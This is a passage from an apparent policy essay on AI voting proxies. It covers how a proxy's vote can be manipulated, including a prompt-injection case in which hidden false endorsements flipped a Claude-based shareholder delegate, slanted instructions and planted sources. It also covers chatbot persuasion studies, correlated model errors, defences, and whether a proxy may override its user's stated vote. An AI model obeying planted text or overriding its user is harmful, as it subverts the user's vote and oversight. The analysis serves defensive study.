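No published test seems to predict how particular people would vote after deliberating and then check the predictions against their actual votes. Jang and colleagues could compare only totals, because the Korean organisers had not released individual answers from the later surveys. Wali and Tayyab mainly compared average changes in opinion. *DeliberationBench* (2026) had 4,088 Americans discuss policy questions with language models and compared the changes in their views with those in earlier deliberative polls. This comparison measures how models influence people, not whether they can predict what informed people would decide.

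Some of the data needed for such a test already exist, since the records from America in One Room are public. Researchers could give a model the briefing and each participant's answers from before the event, and ask it to predict the answers they gave afterwards. The model would have to do better than a proxy that predicts nobody will change their mind. Such a proxy misses everyone who switches, so researchers would need to report separately how many switchers the model finds and how many people it wrongly predicts will switch. They would also have to allow for people who change their answers without any briefing, as the retest ceiling shows some do.

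## How a proxy's vote can be manipulated

People who want a particular result can interfere at several points as a proxy gets the facts it uses to correct its user's beliefs.

| Point of influence | Who could use it, and why | What trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the proposal | Its drafters, to get it passed | The text is public, but wording aimed at AI readers can look ordinary |
| Sources the proxy reads | Campaigns and interest groups on either side | Web pages, which their owners can change or delete after the vote |
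| The proxy's instructions | The company that runs it, for its own benefit or a client's | A record inside the company, and a change in the proxy's answers |
| The underlying model | The developer, or a provider that switches models | A different pattern of votes, with no line of text to explain it |
| The user's own views | Whoever controls the proxy's side of the conversation | A transcript, and a user who sincerely holds the new view |

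### Writing for a machine reader

Andrew Hall, the political scientist who writes Free Systems, built a delegate for his own shareholder votes by giving Claude Opus 4.5 an overview of his views on corporate governance, such as his preference for transparency and distrust of concentrated power. He tested it on a hard case, a proposal that Microsoft report on human-rights risks in its AI systems. The delegate recommended voting no, for the reasons Hall would have given. He then added a false statement to the proposal that large investors and both main advisory firms supported it. Human readers couldn't see the statement, but the model could, and the delegate switched to yes.

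A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as a single stream of text, so a sentence in a document can work as an instruction. Hall thinks his delegate also changed its vote because it treated the false endorsements as true. The attack took him about ten minutes. Software that removes hidden text would stop it, but a drafter can put a false endorsement in plain sight. Hall notes that recent models often, but not always, spot hidden text and object to it.

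Hall also built an adviser on Claude Sonnet 4 that followed the published principles of ISS, the larger of the two advisory firms. It agreed with ISS on over 90 percent of 35 real shareholder proposals. Rewording the proposals swayed this adviser much less than it swayed the same kind of system without the principles. Still, the adviser, like ISS, opposed a proposal that Disney report on its diversity programmes, but switched to supporting it when Hall added a section that called the subject a priority for institutional investors. He doubts that a real proposal could include such a section, because proposals follow a regular format. His experiments show that altered text can change a vote, but he describes only individual flips and gives no overall rate.

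Hall expects the drafters of ballot measures to start testing their wording on the leading models, much as web publishers already write for search engines. Altman (2026) argues in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* that AI makes it cheaper to draft citizens' initiatives and campaign for them, which would make it easier to try many versions. Opponents can run the final text through the same models and show that a plainer wording gets a different answer, but this doesn't prove that anyone chose the wording to sway the models.

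Close votes may be the easiest to attack. Gudiño-Rosero tested models that summarise the views of a group and found that planted text shifted their summaries most when opinion was almost evenly split.

A proxy that searches the web reads pages written by campaigns. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) mentions growing concern about political actors who shape online sources to influence chatbots. If the proxy doesn't save a copy of each page it used, nobody can check later what it read.

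### Changing the instructions or the model

The company that runs a proxy can manipulate its vote directly, because it writes the instructions. Hall found that small changes in their wording, such as emphasising "long-term shareholder value" or "stakeholder accountability", noticeably changed how often his adviser agreed with ISS. He concludes that replacing human advisers with AI moves some of the ideology into the instructions.

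Lee and Souther (2026), in *Beyond Bias*, tested an AI adviser on a much larger scale. They gave Llama-3.3-70B, a model they could run on their own computers, 5,185 shareholder proposals from 2009 to 2021, along with the sponsor's arguments and management's reply. It matched ISS's recommendation 71.7 percent of the time, which rose to 75.0 percent when they added the relevant ISS guideline, where one existed. ISS recommended voting for 74.1 percent of the proposals, so an adviser that always said "for" would have matched it more often than the model did from the texts alone, and almost as often as the model did with the guidelines.

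Lee and Souther also tried Qwen3, a newer model from Alibaba, which matched ISS only 31.7 percent of the time from the texts alone. Since every recommendation is either for or against, the two models must have disagreed on at least 40 percent of the proposals. With the guidelines, Qwen3's agreement with ISS rose to 66.3 percent. A provider could therefore change a large share of its users' votes by switching models or editing the instructions, without changing anything the users had told it.

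Lee and Souther ran a fixed version of the model with its random variation switched off, so anyone with the same files can reproduce every recommendation. A user of a commercial proxy can't reproduce its recommendations if the provider keeps the instructions private and updates the model without notice.

Human advisers can also be influenced by outsiders. Lee and Souther counted the proposals that ISS opposed but the AI adviser, following ISS's own guidelines, supported. These made up 19.9 percent of all proposals at companies that disclosed hiring a governance consultant, and 12.3 percent at other companies. Lee and Souther caution that the consultants may not have caused the difference, since companies that hire them may also lobby in other ways.

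A crude change to a chatbot is easy to notice. In May 2025, as Velez and colleagues recount, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. But if a provider told its proxies to give slightly more weight to forecasts from one side, each answer would still be relevant and probably seem reasonable.

### Changing the user's mind

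A proxy that talks to its user can also change her stated vote so that it matches the vote the proxy casts. In December 2025, *Nature* and *Science* published large experiments on how well chatbots can do this.

For the *Nature* study, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues had 2,306 Americans each talk to a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 presidential election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote. But similar chatbots moved 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles about 10 points towards a candidate they had liked less.

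The effect also reached double digits in an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. People may be easier to persuade on ballot measures because fewer have firm views about them. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to a press release on the study, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

In the *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) examined what makes a chatbot persuasive, using 76,977 responses from British adults in experiments with 19 models and 707 political issues. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked better than any other strategy, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model simply told to be as persuasive as it could.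 The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions.

| | Average condition | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Shift among people who disagreed at first | 15.2 points | 26.5 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

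A typical user of the most persuasive chatbot would thus hear about 16 accurate claims and 6 or 7 inaccurate ones, compared with about 5 and 1 in the average condition. The false claims don't seem to have made the chatbot more persuasive, because when the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. Rand, quoted in Science News, attributes the false claims to a chatbot running out of good facts when it has to supply a great many. Fact-checking a proxy would therefore remove its errors, but perhaps not much of its power to persuade.

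#### Ordinary use

People seldom argue about politics with a chatbot outside paid studies. Velez and colleagues built a chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Even with extra prompts to discuss the economy, 40 percent of these participants never saw basic income mentioned. At the end, the researchers gave some of the other participants a single, openly persuasive conversation about the same policy.

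The researchers estimate that if the policy had been on a ballot, the eight weeks of hidden persuasion would have moved the vote by 1 percentage point, which they couldn't distinguish from zero, while the single conversation would have moved it by 21 points.

The small effect is reassuring about general chatbots, but less so about proxies. The hidden persuasion failed partly because political topics were rare, whereas a voting proxy discusses them all the time. In a side experiment closer to a proxy's situation, the same team asked people to discuss social media with the chatbot. For some participants, the chatbot had hidden instructions to present social media favourably. The table gives the effects in standard deviations so that they can be compared across questions.

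| Type of persuasion | Effect |
|---|---|
| Hidden, when the subject happened to come up | 0.034 |
| Hidden, in a conversation on a set subject | 0.168 |
| Open, in a conversation on a set subject | 0.36 |

The hidden slant was about five times as effective when the researchers chose the topic, although the comparison is rough because the topics differed. About 60 percent of that effect remained three weeks later.

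People whose chatbots had argued about basic income rated the chatbots as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using them. But a user who has asked her proxy to correct her mistakes expects it to disagree with her, so she may be less suspicious when it does.

### When manipulation looks like information

In delegate mode, a user can catch a manipulated proxy by comparing its vote with their own. If Maria would vote yes on the rent cap and her proxy votes no, something has gone wrong. This check doesn't work for a proxy meant to vote as she would if fully informed, because that proxy is supposed to depart from her stated vote when she is mistaken.

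Suppose again that Maria gives tenants' stability a weight of 0.6 and the supply of housing a weight of 0.4. If the cap's true effects are +0.8 on stability and −0.9 on supply, the weighted total is +0.12 and her informed vote is yes. Now a landlords' group publishes a misleading report, and the proxy lowers its estimate of the effect on stability to +0.5. The total falls to −0.06 and the vote changes to no. The proxy still uses Maria's weights and tells her that the cap would help tenants less than she thought, exactly as it would if it were making an honest correction.

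A list of accurate facts can mislead a user if someone has left out the facts on the other side, so checking that each statement is true isn't enough to rule out manipulation. A proxy informs its user if it selects and weighs evidence by how much the evidence reveals about a measure's effects, whichever vote results. It manipulates her, or passes on someone else's manipulation, if somebody has selected or shaped the evidence to produce a particular vote. Nobody can tell which has happened from a single answer, but a few tests can provide clues.

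#### Equal treatment of opposing evidence

Researchers could write two versions of a study that are identical except that one finds the cap helps tenants and the other finds it harms them. They could then check whether the proxy's estimate moves equally far in each direction. A proxy with slanted instructions would probably fail this test.

An honest proxy could also fail the test, because after reading forty good studies that agree, it should trust a new one less if it contradicts them. Studies also differ in quality, and somebody has to judge which ones deserve equal treatment. A dishonest campaign could pay for ten reports and mislead a proxy that passes the test, if the proxy considers each report fairly and doesn't notice that they share a sponsor.

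Chatbots can also treat candidates unequally when their instructions are identical. In the *Nature* experiments, all the chatbots were told to stick to facts, but those arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

#### Stable results when the facts are reordered

The definition of an informed vote requires that the order of the facts doesn't change the result. A designer can shuffle the facts a few dozen times, reword them, and see whether the proxy's vote stays the same. This test should catch votes that depend on a striking phrase or on whichever argument came last. Hall similarly recommends warning the user whenever a small change in wording flips the recommendation.

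This test won't catch a false figure, because the figure is false wherever it appears. If the proxy relies on the landlords' report, it will vote no every time. A model that rejects nearly every measure would also pass. And when the arguments are finely balanced, a proxy that hasn't been manipulated may still vote differently on different runs, so an unstable vote is a reason to ask the user but doesn't prove tampering.

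#### Acceptance once the user knows the cause

The proxy could tell Maria that her vote changed because of one report, that a landlords' group paid for the report, and that she would vote yes without it. If she then rejects the change, the proxy should not treat the changed vote as her informed vote.

There is some evidence that disclosure of this kind reduces a chatbot's influence. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults each talked to a persuasive chatbot about one of 60 policies. With no disclosure, their opinions moved by 12.6 points out of 100. A prominent label identifying the chatbot as an AI, of the kind new European rules call for, made no difference, probably because nearly everyone already knew. When participants also saw the chatbot's goal and its actual instructions, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

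The remaining 6.3 points may mean that participants found some of the arguments good, or that they failed to resist persuasion they knew was happening. If a user accepts a change after learning what caused it, that is therefore only weak evidence that the change is legitimate. Rejection is also ambiguous, since Maria might dismiss a correct forecast because she dislikes landlords. The participants also learned the chatbot's purpose before they talked to it, whereas Maria would learn the cause after her proxy had presented the new conclusion, when she might be more inclined to defend it.

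A proxy might also get its user to press "approve" on a new vote without convincing her. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 British adults, in which chatbots urged people to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the chatbot versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Asking the user to explain the new vote in her own words would be a better check than her approval alone, though it would take some of the time the proxy was meant to save.

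All of this assumes that the proxy reports the cause honestly. A provider that has changed the proxy's instructions can also change the explanation the proxy gives.

### One mistake in many votes

An attacker gains more from manipulation when many people's proxies run on the same model, because wording that works on one can be used on all of them. Even without an attacker, shared mistakes are more dangerous than separate ones. Suppose 100,000 people use proxies to vote on a measure that 52 percent of them would support if informed, and each proxy has a 10 percent chance of casting the wrong vote.

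| | Errors are independent | All proxies make the same error |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given user's vote is wrong | 10% | 10% |
| Share of yes votes | About 51.6%, almost every time | 52% nine times in ten, 48% one time in ten |
| Chance that the measure wrongly fails | Practically zero | 10% |

Independent errors mostly cancel out. The expected share of yes votes is 0.52 × 0.9 + 0.48 × 0.1 = 51.6 percent, and the actual share would seldom differ from that by more than a fifth of a point. Shared errors don't cancel out, but testing one proxy at a time wouldn't reveal whether errors are shared, because every user faces the same 10 percent risk in both columns. An attacker could defeat the measure by changing only one yes in 20 to a no, which would reduce support from 52 to 49.4 percent.

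An obvious remedy is to have several AI agents check each vote, but it helps only if they make different mistakes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, express this as the number of independent forecasters that a group is worth:

effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*),

where *N* is the number of agents and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. With *ρ* = 0, ten agents are worth ten. The researchers measured a correlation of 0.70 between agents running on the same small model, which makes ten of them worth only about 1.4. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*ρ*. Across four different models, the correlation was 0.40, and ten agents were worth about 2.2.

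Larger models from different companies may be no more independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. By the formula, those three models together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice tests, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies, so as models improve they will make fewer mistakes but may share more of those that remain.

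These studies used test questions and forecasts, so they don't show that the same planted text would fool every model. The large disagreement between Llama and Qwen3 on shareholder proposals suggests that models differ more when a question involves values. If so, a mixture of models would be harder to attack with a single text, but a user's vote could also depend on which model her proxy runs on.

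### Defences

Hall advises designers to have the proxy judge a proposal by what it would require and ignore its claims about who supports it. This would probably have protected his delegate, but endorsements are useful to some people. If Maria trusts her tenants' union, its position is relevant to her vote. The proxy could look up that position on the union's website and disregard the proposal's claims about it.

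Developers can also screen documents for planted instructions and train models to resist them. Gudiño-Rosero combined both defences and substantially reduced successful attacks, but some still worked. He warns that better detectors may lead attackers to use subtler methods. Neither defence helps when an attacker plants a false report that looks ordinary.

A short warning helps protect users from AI persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking with a chatbot that argued for one side, some participants read a note saying that people can instruct AI models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. The note reduced the change in their opinions by about 48 percent, without significantly reducing their trust in AI generally. Also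 telling them which side the chatbot would argue for had no measurable additional effect.

The warning might also make people doubt a proxy's honest corrections. The experiments didn't test this, because all their chatbots were trying to persuade. If the warning also made Maria half as likely to believe that the cap exempts her building, it would keep her from her informed vote. Orchinik and Rand call for research on how to make people more discerning rather than more sceptical of everything.

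A provider could make tampering easier to trace by saving every page the proxy read, the model version and the full instructions, and letting the user see which of them changed her vote. She could learn from this record that a landlords' report decided her vote, but not whether the report is right. The record also helps only if outsiders can trust it. Altman proposes independent audits and AI platforms run in the public interest. Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear somewhere in what a chatbot says, so auditors who regularly ask the same questions could notice when the answers change. The auditors could still miss a slant that the provider applies only to certain users, such as undecided voters in one city.

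Hall concludes that people should treat an AI proxy as one adviser among several and not let it vote alone. This protects users who read the proxy's reasons, but many may not, just as few users of the deliberation site Habermolt revised what their agents had written. A proxy could make checking easier by asking its user to confirm only the votes that depend on a single source or that change when the proxy rewords the evidence. An attacker who knows this rule could plant the same false claim in several places, so the proxy would also have to check whether its sources got the claim from each other.

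## When a proxy may vote against what its user says

Suppose Maria's proxy is honest and has good sources. She would vote yes on the rent cap because she expects it to keep tenants in their homes without reducing the supply of housing. The evidence suggests a smaller benefit for tenants and a large loss of supply. With her own weights, the total is −0.12, so her informed vote is no. If the proxy votes no, it *overrides* her, meaning that its vote differs from her stated one. Whether it may override her depends partly on how often it would be wrong, but also on whether she still has the right to decide her vote when she is mistaken.

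### The case for overriding

In 1995 the political theorist Robert Goodin argued that when people choose in ignorance, their choice gives a "misleading indication" of what they want, and that anyone who hopes to serve them has to disregard it. On this view, a vote is fallible evidence of what the voter wants. Maria wants secure tenants and enough flats, and her yes is a poor guide to that.

Ahlstrom-Vij, who quotes Goodin, adds an argument from regret. In the example, a voter chooses between two economic policies that differ only in that one sharply reduces immigration. He picks that one because he wrongly believes immigration harms the economy. When he learns the truth, he regrets his own vote more than a stranger's vote for the same policy. Ahlstrom-Vij concludes that the voter had acted against what he really preferred all along, and had not simply changed his preference since.

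A simpler explanation for the extra regret is that people feel responsible for their own actions. A former supporter of the death penalty may regret his old votes far more than a stranger's, even though his votes expressed exactly what he wanted at the time. The voter in the example also feels regret only after seeing and accepting the evidence, whereas a proxy that overrides Maria acts before she has done either.

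Overriding people for their own good is paternalism. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that paternalism is most objectionable when a choice mainly affects the chooser, as with wearing a seat belt, whereas a vote affects everyone. This is true, but it makes protecting other people from Maria's mistakes the reason for overriding her. For the same reason, a proxy could overrule her values, since selfish values can also harm others. It would then be a trustee for the public. A personal proxy has to justify overriding Maria on the ground that it serves her, and that justification is fully open to the charge of paternalism.

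### The case against

Voters also exercise a share of public authority, and they don't lose that share by being badly informed. An estate agent who thinks a client is selling her house because of a foolish forecast can tell her so, but can't cancel the sale. Similarly, someone who knows more than Maria about rent control has a reason to talk to her, but that doesn't give them the right to vote in her place.

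*Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) identifies six things that make democracy valuable. It treats citizens as equals, gives officials their authority, and lets people take part in public life. It gives losers a reason to accept defeat, allows people to change their minds through contact with each other, and draws on what many people know. Overrides might improve decisions, but they do little for the other values. A government elected by corrected votes could claim only that the voters would have chosen it if they had known more.

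Ahlstrom-Vij regards voting as just a means to government that follows people's preferences. The budget experiment by Anthis and colleagues provides some evidence that people don't see it that way. Participants were more satisfied when they joined a discussion themselves than when an AI agent represented them. If they cared only about getting their views across, how accurately they thought the agent had represented them should explain much of that gap, but it explained virtually none. One participant complained of having had "no agency in the discussion".

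This suggests people value taking part for its own sake, although it is weak evidence about elections. The participants were dividing a practice budget, and some may simply have enjoyed the conversation. They also rated the two procedures about equally fair.

### What Maria might mean by yes

Overriding a user's stated vote is easiest to defend when the user has misread the ballot. Suppose a yes vote would repeal an existing cap, but Maria says yes because she thinks it would keep the cap. The proxy can confirm her mistake from the text of the measure, and by voting no it carries out her decision to keep the cap.

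A forecast is different. Maria might accept it as soon as she saw it, or she might understand it but distrust the economists who made it. She might have promised her tenants' union to vote yes. She might also want to show the council that tenants are angry about rents, whatever this cap would do. Her weights of 0.6 for tenants' stability and 0.4 for supply don't include any of this.

The proxy can't tell which of these is true without asking her, and once she answers, it doesn't need to override her. The power to override therefore matters only when the proxy can't reach her, or when asking would be more trouble for her than a better vote is worth.

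### Four rules for a proxy

| Rule | What happens to Maria's vote | What she has to agree to |
|---|---|---|
| Advise only | The proxy shows her the forecast and she fills in her own ballot | Using the proxy |
| Ask when the votes differ | The proxy shows her the facts that would change her vote, then follows her answer | Being interrupted, and what happens if she doesn't reply |
| Override under a mandate she can revoke | The proxy tells her it will vote no, and does so unless she objects in time | The kinds of mistake it may correct, with notice each time |
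| Override freely | The proxy votes no, and she may never find out | All its future judgments, before she has seen any of them |

Ahlstrom-Vij offers voters a simple version of the first rule. The Cardiff University post links to an online tool that estimates how a person would vote if fully informed, and suggests that readers take the estimate into account. Giving advice this way raises few questions of consent, but it saves little time if the user still has to decide every item.

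The second and third rules differ mainly in what happens when Maria doesn't reply. A proxy that asks her can then cast her stated vote or abstain, while a proxy with a mandate casts the informed vote. Few users of the deliberation site Habermolt revised what their agents had submitted, so silence may be common. If users can revoke a mandate but seldom look at it, it would work much like a free override.

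Nobody can meaningfully consent to the fourth rule. Maria would be agreeing to corrections on subjects that haven't come up yet, made by a model that the provider may replace next year.

#### How often an override would be wrong

A proxy can be right about most votes and still be wrong in a large share of its overrides, because it overrides only when it disagrees with its user. Suppose that over several elections Maria states a vote on 100 items, and her informed vote differs on 10 of them. The proxy finds 8 of those 10. It also wrongly concludes that she is mistaken on 5 percent of the other 90 items, which is 4.5 on average. It is then right about her informed vote on 93.5 percent of the items, but 4.5 of its 12.5 overrides, or 36 percent, are wrong.

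Whether that is acceptable depends on how much Maria minds each kind of error. Let *q* be the chance that an override is right, here 0.64. Suppose it costs her 1 unit if the proxy follows a mistaken stated vote and *k* units if it wrongly overrides her. Following her then has an expected cost of *q*, and overriding her has an expected cost of *k*(1 − *q*), so overriding is better only if

*q* > *k* / (1 + *k*).

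If she minds both errors equally, the threshold is 50 percent and the proxy should override. If she minds a wrong override three times as much as the other error, the threshold is 75 percent and the proxy should not override. Asking her about the 12 or 13 disputed items avoids both errors, as long as the proxy presents the facts fairly and her answer settles the question. With *k* = 3, asking is worthwhile if the burden of each question on her is less than 0.64 units.

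The best general rule is therefore for the proxy to ask its user, with a mandate to act without asking in a few narrow cases. Maria could, for example, authorise her proxy to correct a vote when she has misread which side a yes vote supports. She might not want to authorise it to act on contested forecasts.

### What the law allows

Overrides face a legal obstacle in public elections. Article 25 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most countries have joined, calls for voting by secret ballot. Secrecy makes it hard to buy votes or to punish people for them, because nobody can check how a person voted. A proxy that cast votes and kept a record of its reasons would create the proof that a vote buyer or a bullying employer needs. Britain and some other countries let voters appoint a proxy to cast their ballots, but the proxy must be a person.

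English law also doesn't let anyone decide how another person votes, even when that person can't decide for themselves. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 lets other people make decisions for adults who lack the mental capacity to make them, but section 29 excludes voting in elections for public office and in referendums. Alzheimer's Society's *Can people with dementia vote?* explains that nobody needs mental capacity to vote, and that people with dementia choose for themselves whether and how to do so.

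Section 29 limits only what the Act itself permits, so it doesn't settle whether a healthy adult may delegate her vote to software. But it fits badly with the case for overrides. If a daughter may not vote on behalf of a father who no longer understands the ballot, Maria's one false belief about housing seems a poor reason to let software overrule her.

The first two rules are easier to reconcile with election law if the user marks the ballot herself. Company law is more permissive because shareholders have long been able to appoint others to vote their shares, with or without instructions. Letting a proxy override its user is therefore more realistic for shares than for public elections.

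### What medical surrogates show

Relatives often have to make medical decisions for patients who can't speak for themselves. Under the standard of *substituted judgment*, the relative, or *surrogate*, tries to choose what the patient would have chosen. Under the *best interests* standard, the surrogate chooses what would be best for the patient. A surrogate following the first standard resembles a proxy that aims for the user's informed vote, and one following the second resembles a trustee.

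Nobody can observe what an unconscious patient wants, so researchers ask patients what they would want in hypothetical illnesses and ask their surrogates to predict the answers. In one scenario, a major stroke has left the patient in a coma and dependent on a breathing machine. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review by David Shalowitz and colleagues of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* reports that the surrogates were right 68 percent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than relatives assigned by law.

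Even that figure may overstate surrogates' accuracy. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patient-surrogate pairs considered whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. Surrogates predicted 96 percent of the answers correctly, but 97.5 percent of the patients wanted the drug, so predicting yes for everyone would have been more accurate. Surrogates identified only one of the five patients who refused it. Across four scenarios, agreement averaged 76.5 percent but was hardly better than chance once the researchers adjusted for how common each answer was.

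Talking with the patient beforehand doesn't reliably make surrogates more accurate. The Shalowitz review found no significant improvement, and *I Wish I Knew* notes that such conversations seem only to make surrogates less likely to answer that they don't know. Some smaller studies are more encouraging, including one in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* in which surrogates became more accurate after listening to the patient discuss their values with a researcher. The risk for a proxy is that a friendly conversation with the user makes it more confident without making it more accurate.

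Surrogates don't always try to predict the patient's choice. In one American study, 78 percent of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people believed they should respect their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put their own wishes aside. A trustee model that drifts towards its own default has a similar fault, but one model's default can affect millions of users at once.

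Researchers have proposed using algorithms to predict what patients would want. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 surrogates, people who had made medical decisions for someone else. Twenty-one supported the idea, but a common view was that surrogates should decide how to use the prediction. The other five would not use one, because they based decisions on the patient's best interests. Some interviewees worried that hospitals might use the predictions to deny expensive care.

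The comparison with medicine gives little support for overriding Maria. A surrogate acts because the patient can't answer and somebody has to decide. Maria can usually answer, and if she can't, the proxy can abstain. She is more like a conscious patient who refuses an operation because of a false belief. The doctor must explain the facts and ask again, but may not operate if the patient still refuses.

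### Agents that make concessions

An agent that represents its user in a discussion can depart from her views by conceding a point, even if it never votes. The user then has to consent to how the agent argues. Anthis and colleagues asked participants whether an agent should "maintain and defend" its user's opinions as new information comes up, or "learn and adapt" them. A provider could offer the same choice as a setting. They also asked how important it is that agents change their minds only when the person they represent would, which is closer to the idea of an informed vote.

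People's own views change. Participants changed their own budgets by moving an average of 15.4 percent of the money between priorities when they joined the discussion themselves, and nearly as much, 13.9 percent, when an agent spoke for them. Part of both figures may be inconsistency, since few people would divide a budget the same way twice.

How an agent argues also affects how much its user gets. The researchers ran 6,000 discussions between agents for simulated users, all using Google's Gemini models. On average, a user's preferred budget overlapped with the group's final budget by 75.0 percent, compared with 68.8 percent for groups in which the user had no agent, so having an agent increased the overlap by about 6 percentage points.

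| Instruction to the agent | Change in overlap |
|---|---|
| State the user's preferences in numbers | +2.5 points |
| Exaggerate those numbers | +2.1 points |
| Be one step less cooperative on a ten-point scale | +0.3 points |
| Write ten more words per message | +0.4 points |

If the effect of cooperativeness is steady across the scale, moving from the most to the least cooperative setting adds about 3 points, or half the effect of representation itself. In a similar experiment with models from five companies, agents using Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those using Mistral Large the least. A user who tells her agent to be reasonable may therefore unknowingly lose influence to users who make theirs stubborn. The provider should at least tell users about this before they choose.

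### Correcting a whole electorate

Some philosophers would correct votes during the count. In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan sketches a "government by simulated oracle", in which officials would survey the public and simulate what it would want if everyone were fully informed. Ahlstrom-Vij develops a similar plan he calls *modelled democracy*, in which voters would have a long interview about politics instead of filling in a ballot. A statistical model like the one he tried on the EU referendum would then estimate the result if voters were informed, and that estimate would decide the election.

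Brennan classes his version as a form of *epistocracy*, or rule by the knowledgeable. Ahlstrom-Vij rejects that label because everyone still takes part. He expects people to accept the results, citing research that people obey laws more readily when they feel officials have listened to them, even if the decision goes against them. But losing a vote is different from having your own answer changed before the count, and a long interview might make the change feel worse.

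#### Whose answers count

Everyone takes part in modelled democracy, but their votes don't count equally. Suppose five tenants have quiz scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the model fits a straight line to their votes, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Estimated informed support is the line's height at a score of 1, which the standard line-fitting formula gives as a weighted sum of the five votes.

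| Quiz score | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the vote | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The best-informed tenant has three times the influence she would have in an ordinary count. The least informed has a negative weight, because the model treats her yes as evidence that support falls as knowledge rises. She can therefore help the measure pass by saying that she opposes it. Ahlstrom-Vij's model uses a curve and many personal characteristics, so its weights would differ, but it also extrapolates from the less informed to the fully informed. This makes his plan look more like epistocracy than he acknowledges.

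The model's designer also has influence. A reader commenting on the Cardiff post warns of "conceptual gerrymandering", in which a designer tries thousands of ways of grouping voters and keeps the one that gives the result they want.

#### Hidden differences between informed and uninformed people

The philosopher David Estlund holds that a political system is legitimate only if nobody can reasonably object to it. He raised the *demographic objection* to John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. Educated people may share biases, perhaps because they tend to be wealthier or whiter, and these biases could outweigh the benefit of their education. Adjusting for wealth and race doesn't fully answer the objection, because educated people may also share biases nobody has identified.

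Ahlstrom-Vij replies that if critics can name a missing factor, statisticians can add it to the model, and that critics who can't name one are demanding certainty. No electoral system could meet that standard, since turnout and district boundaries also distort results. This reply works against the mere possibility of bias, but less well if there are specific reasons to expect bias.

Ingham and Wiens give such reasons in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*. They compare political knowledge to statins, drugs that reduce the risk of heart disease. People who take statins may still have a higher risk than people who don't, because doctors prescribe the drugs to people at risk. Similarly, learning about politics might help everyone vote better, but the people who choose to learn might still vote worse than those who don't, because many of them may be partisans looking for arguments to support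 their side.

Suppose learning the facts raises any voter's chance of choosing the better option by 10 points. Without the facts, partisans have a 40 percent chance and everyone else has a 60 percent chance. Half the electorate is informed.

| Half of the electorate | Partisans | Others | Choose the better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 80% of them, right half the time | 20% of them, right 70% of the time | 54% |
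| Uninformed | 20% of them, right 40% of the time | 80% of them, right 60% of the time | 56% |
| Uninformed, after really learning the facts | 20% of them, right half the time | 80% of them, right 70% of the time | 66% |

Today 55 percent of the electorate chooses the better option. Actually informing everyone would raise this to 60 percent. A simulation without data on who is partisan would count everyone as voting like the informed half, which would lower it to 54 percent.

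Brennan argues in *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* that some forms of epistocracy avoid the demographic objection and that the objection to the others relies on questionable empirical assumptions. As Ingham and Wiens describe it, part of his argument is that people don't mostly vote out of self-interest, so an electorate with a larger share of advantaged people need not favour them. But nobody in the example above votes selfishly, and the problem still arises, because whatever leads people to learn about politics also affects how they vote.

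The objection applies even if Ahlstrom-Vij's model is meant to find only what people would prefer if informed, not the best option, because the simulation would give uninformed people the preferences of partisans. Ingham and Wiens go further and conclude that there is no reason to expect an epistocratic electorate to vote better. There is some evidence in favor of simulated preferences, though. Sturgis found that a simulation and a deliberative poll gave broadly similar totals, which supports using simulations to study public opinion but is weak evidence for replacing elections with them.

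#### Accepting the result

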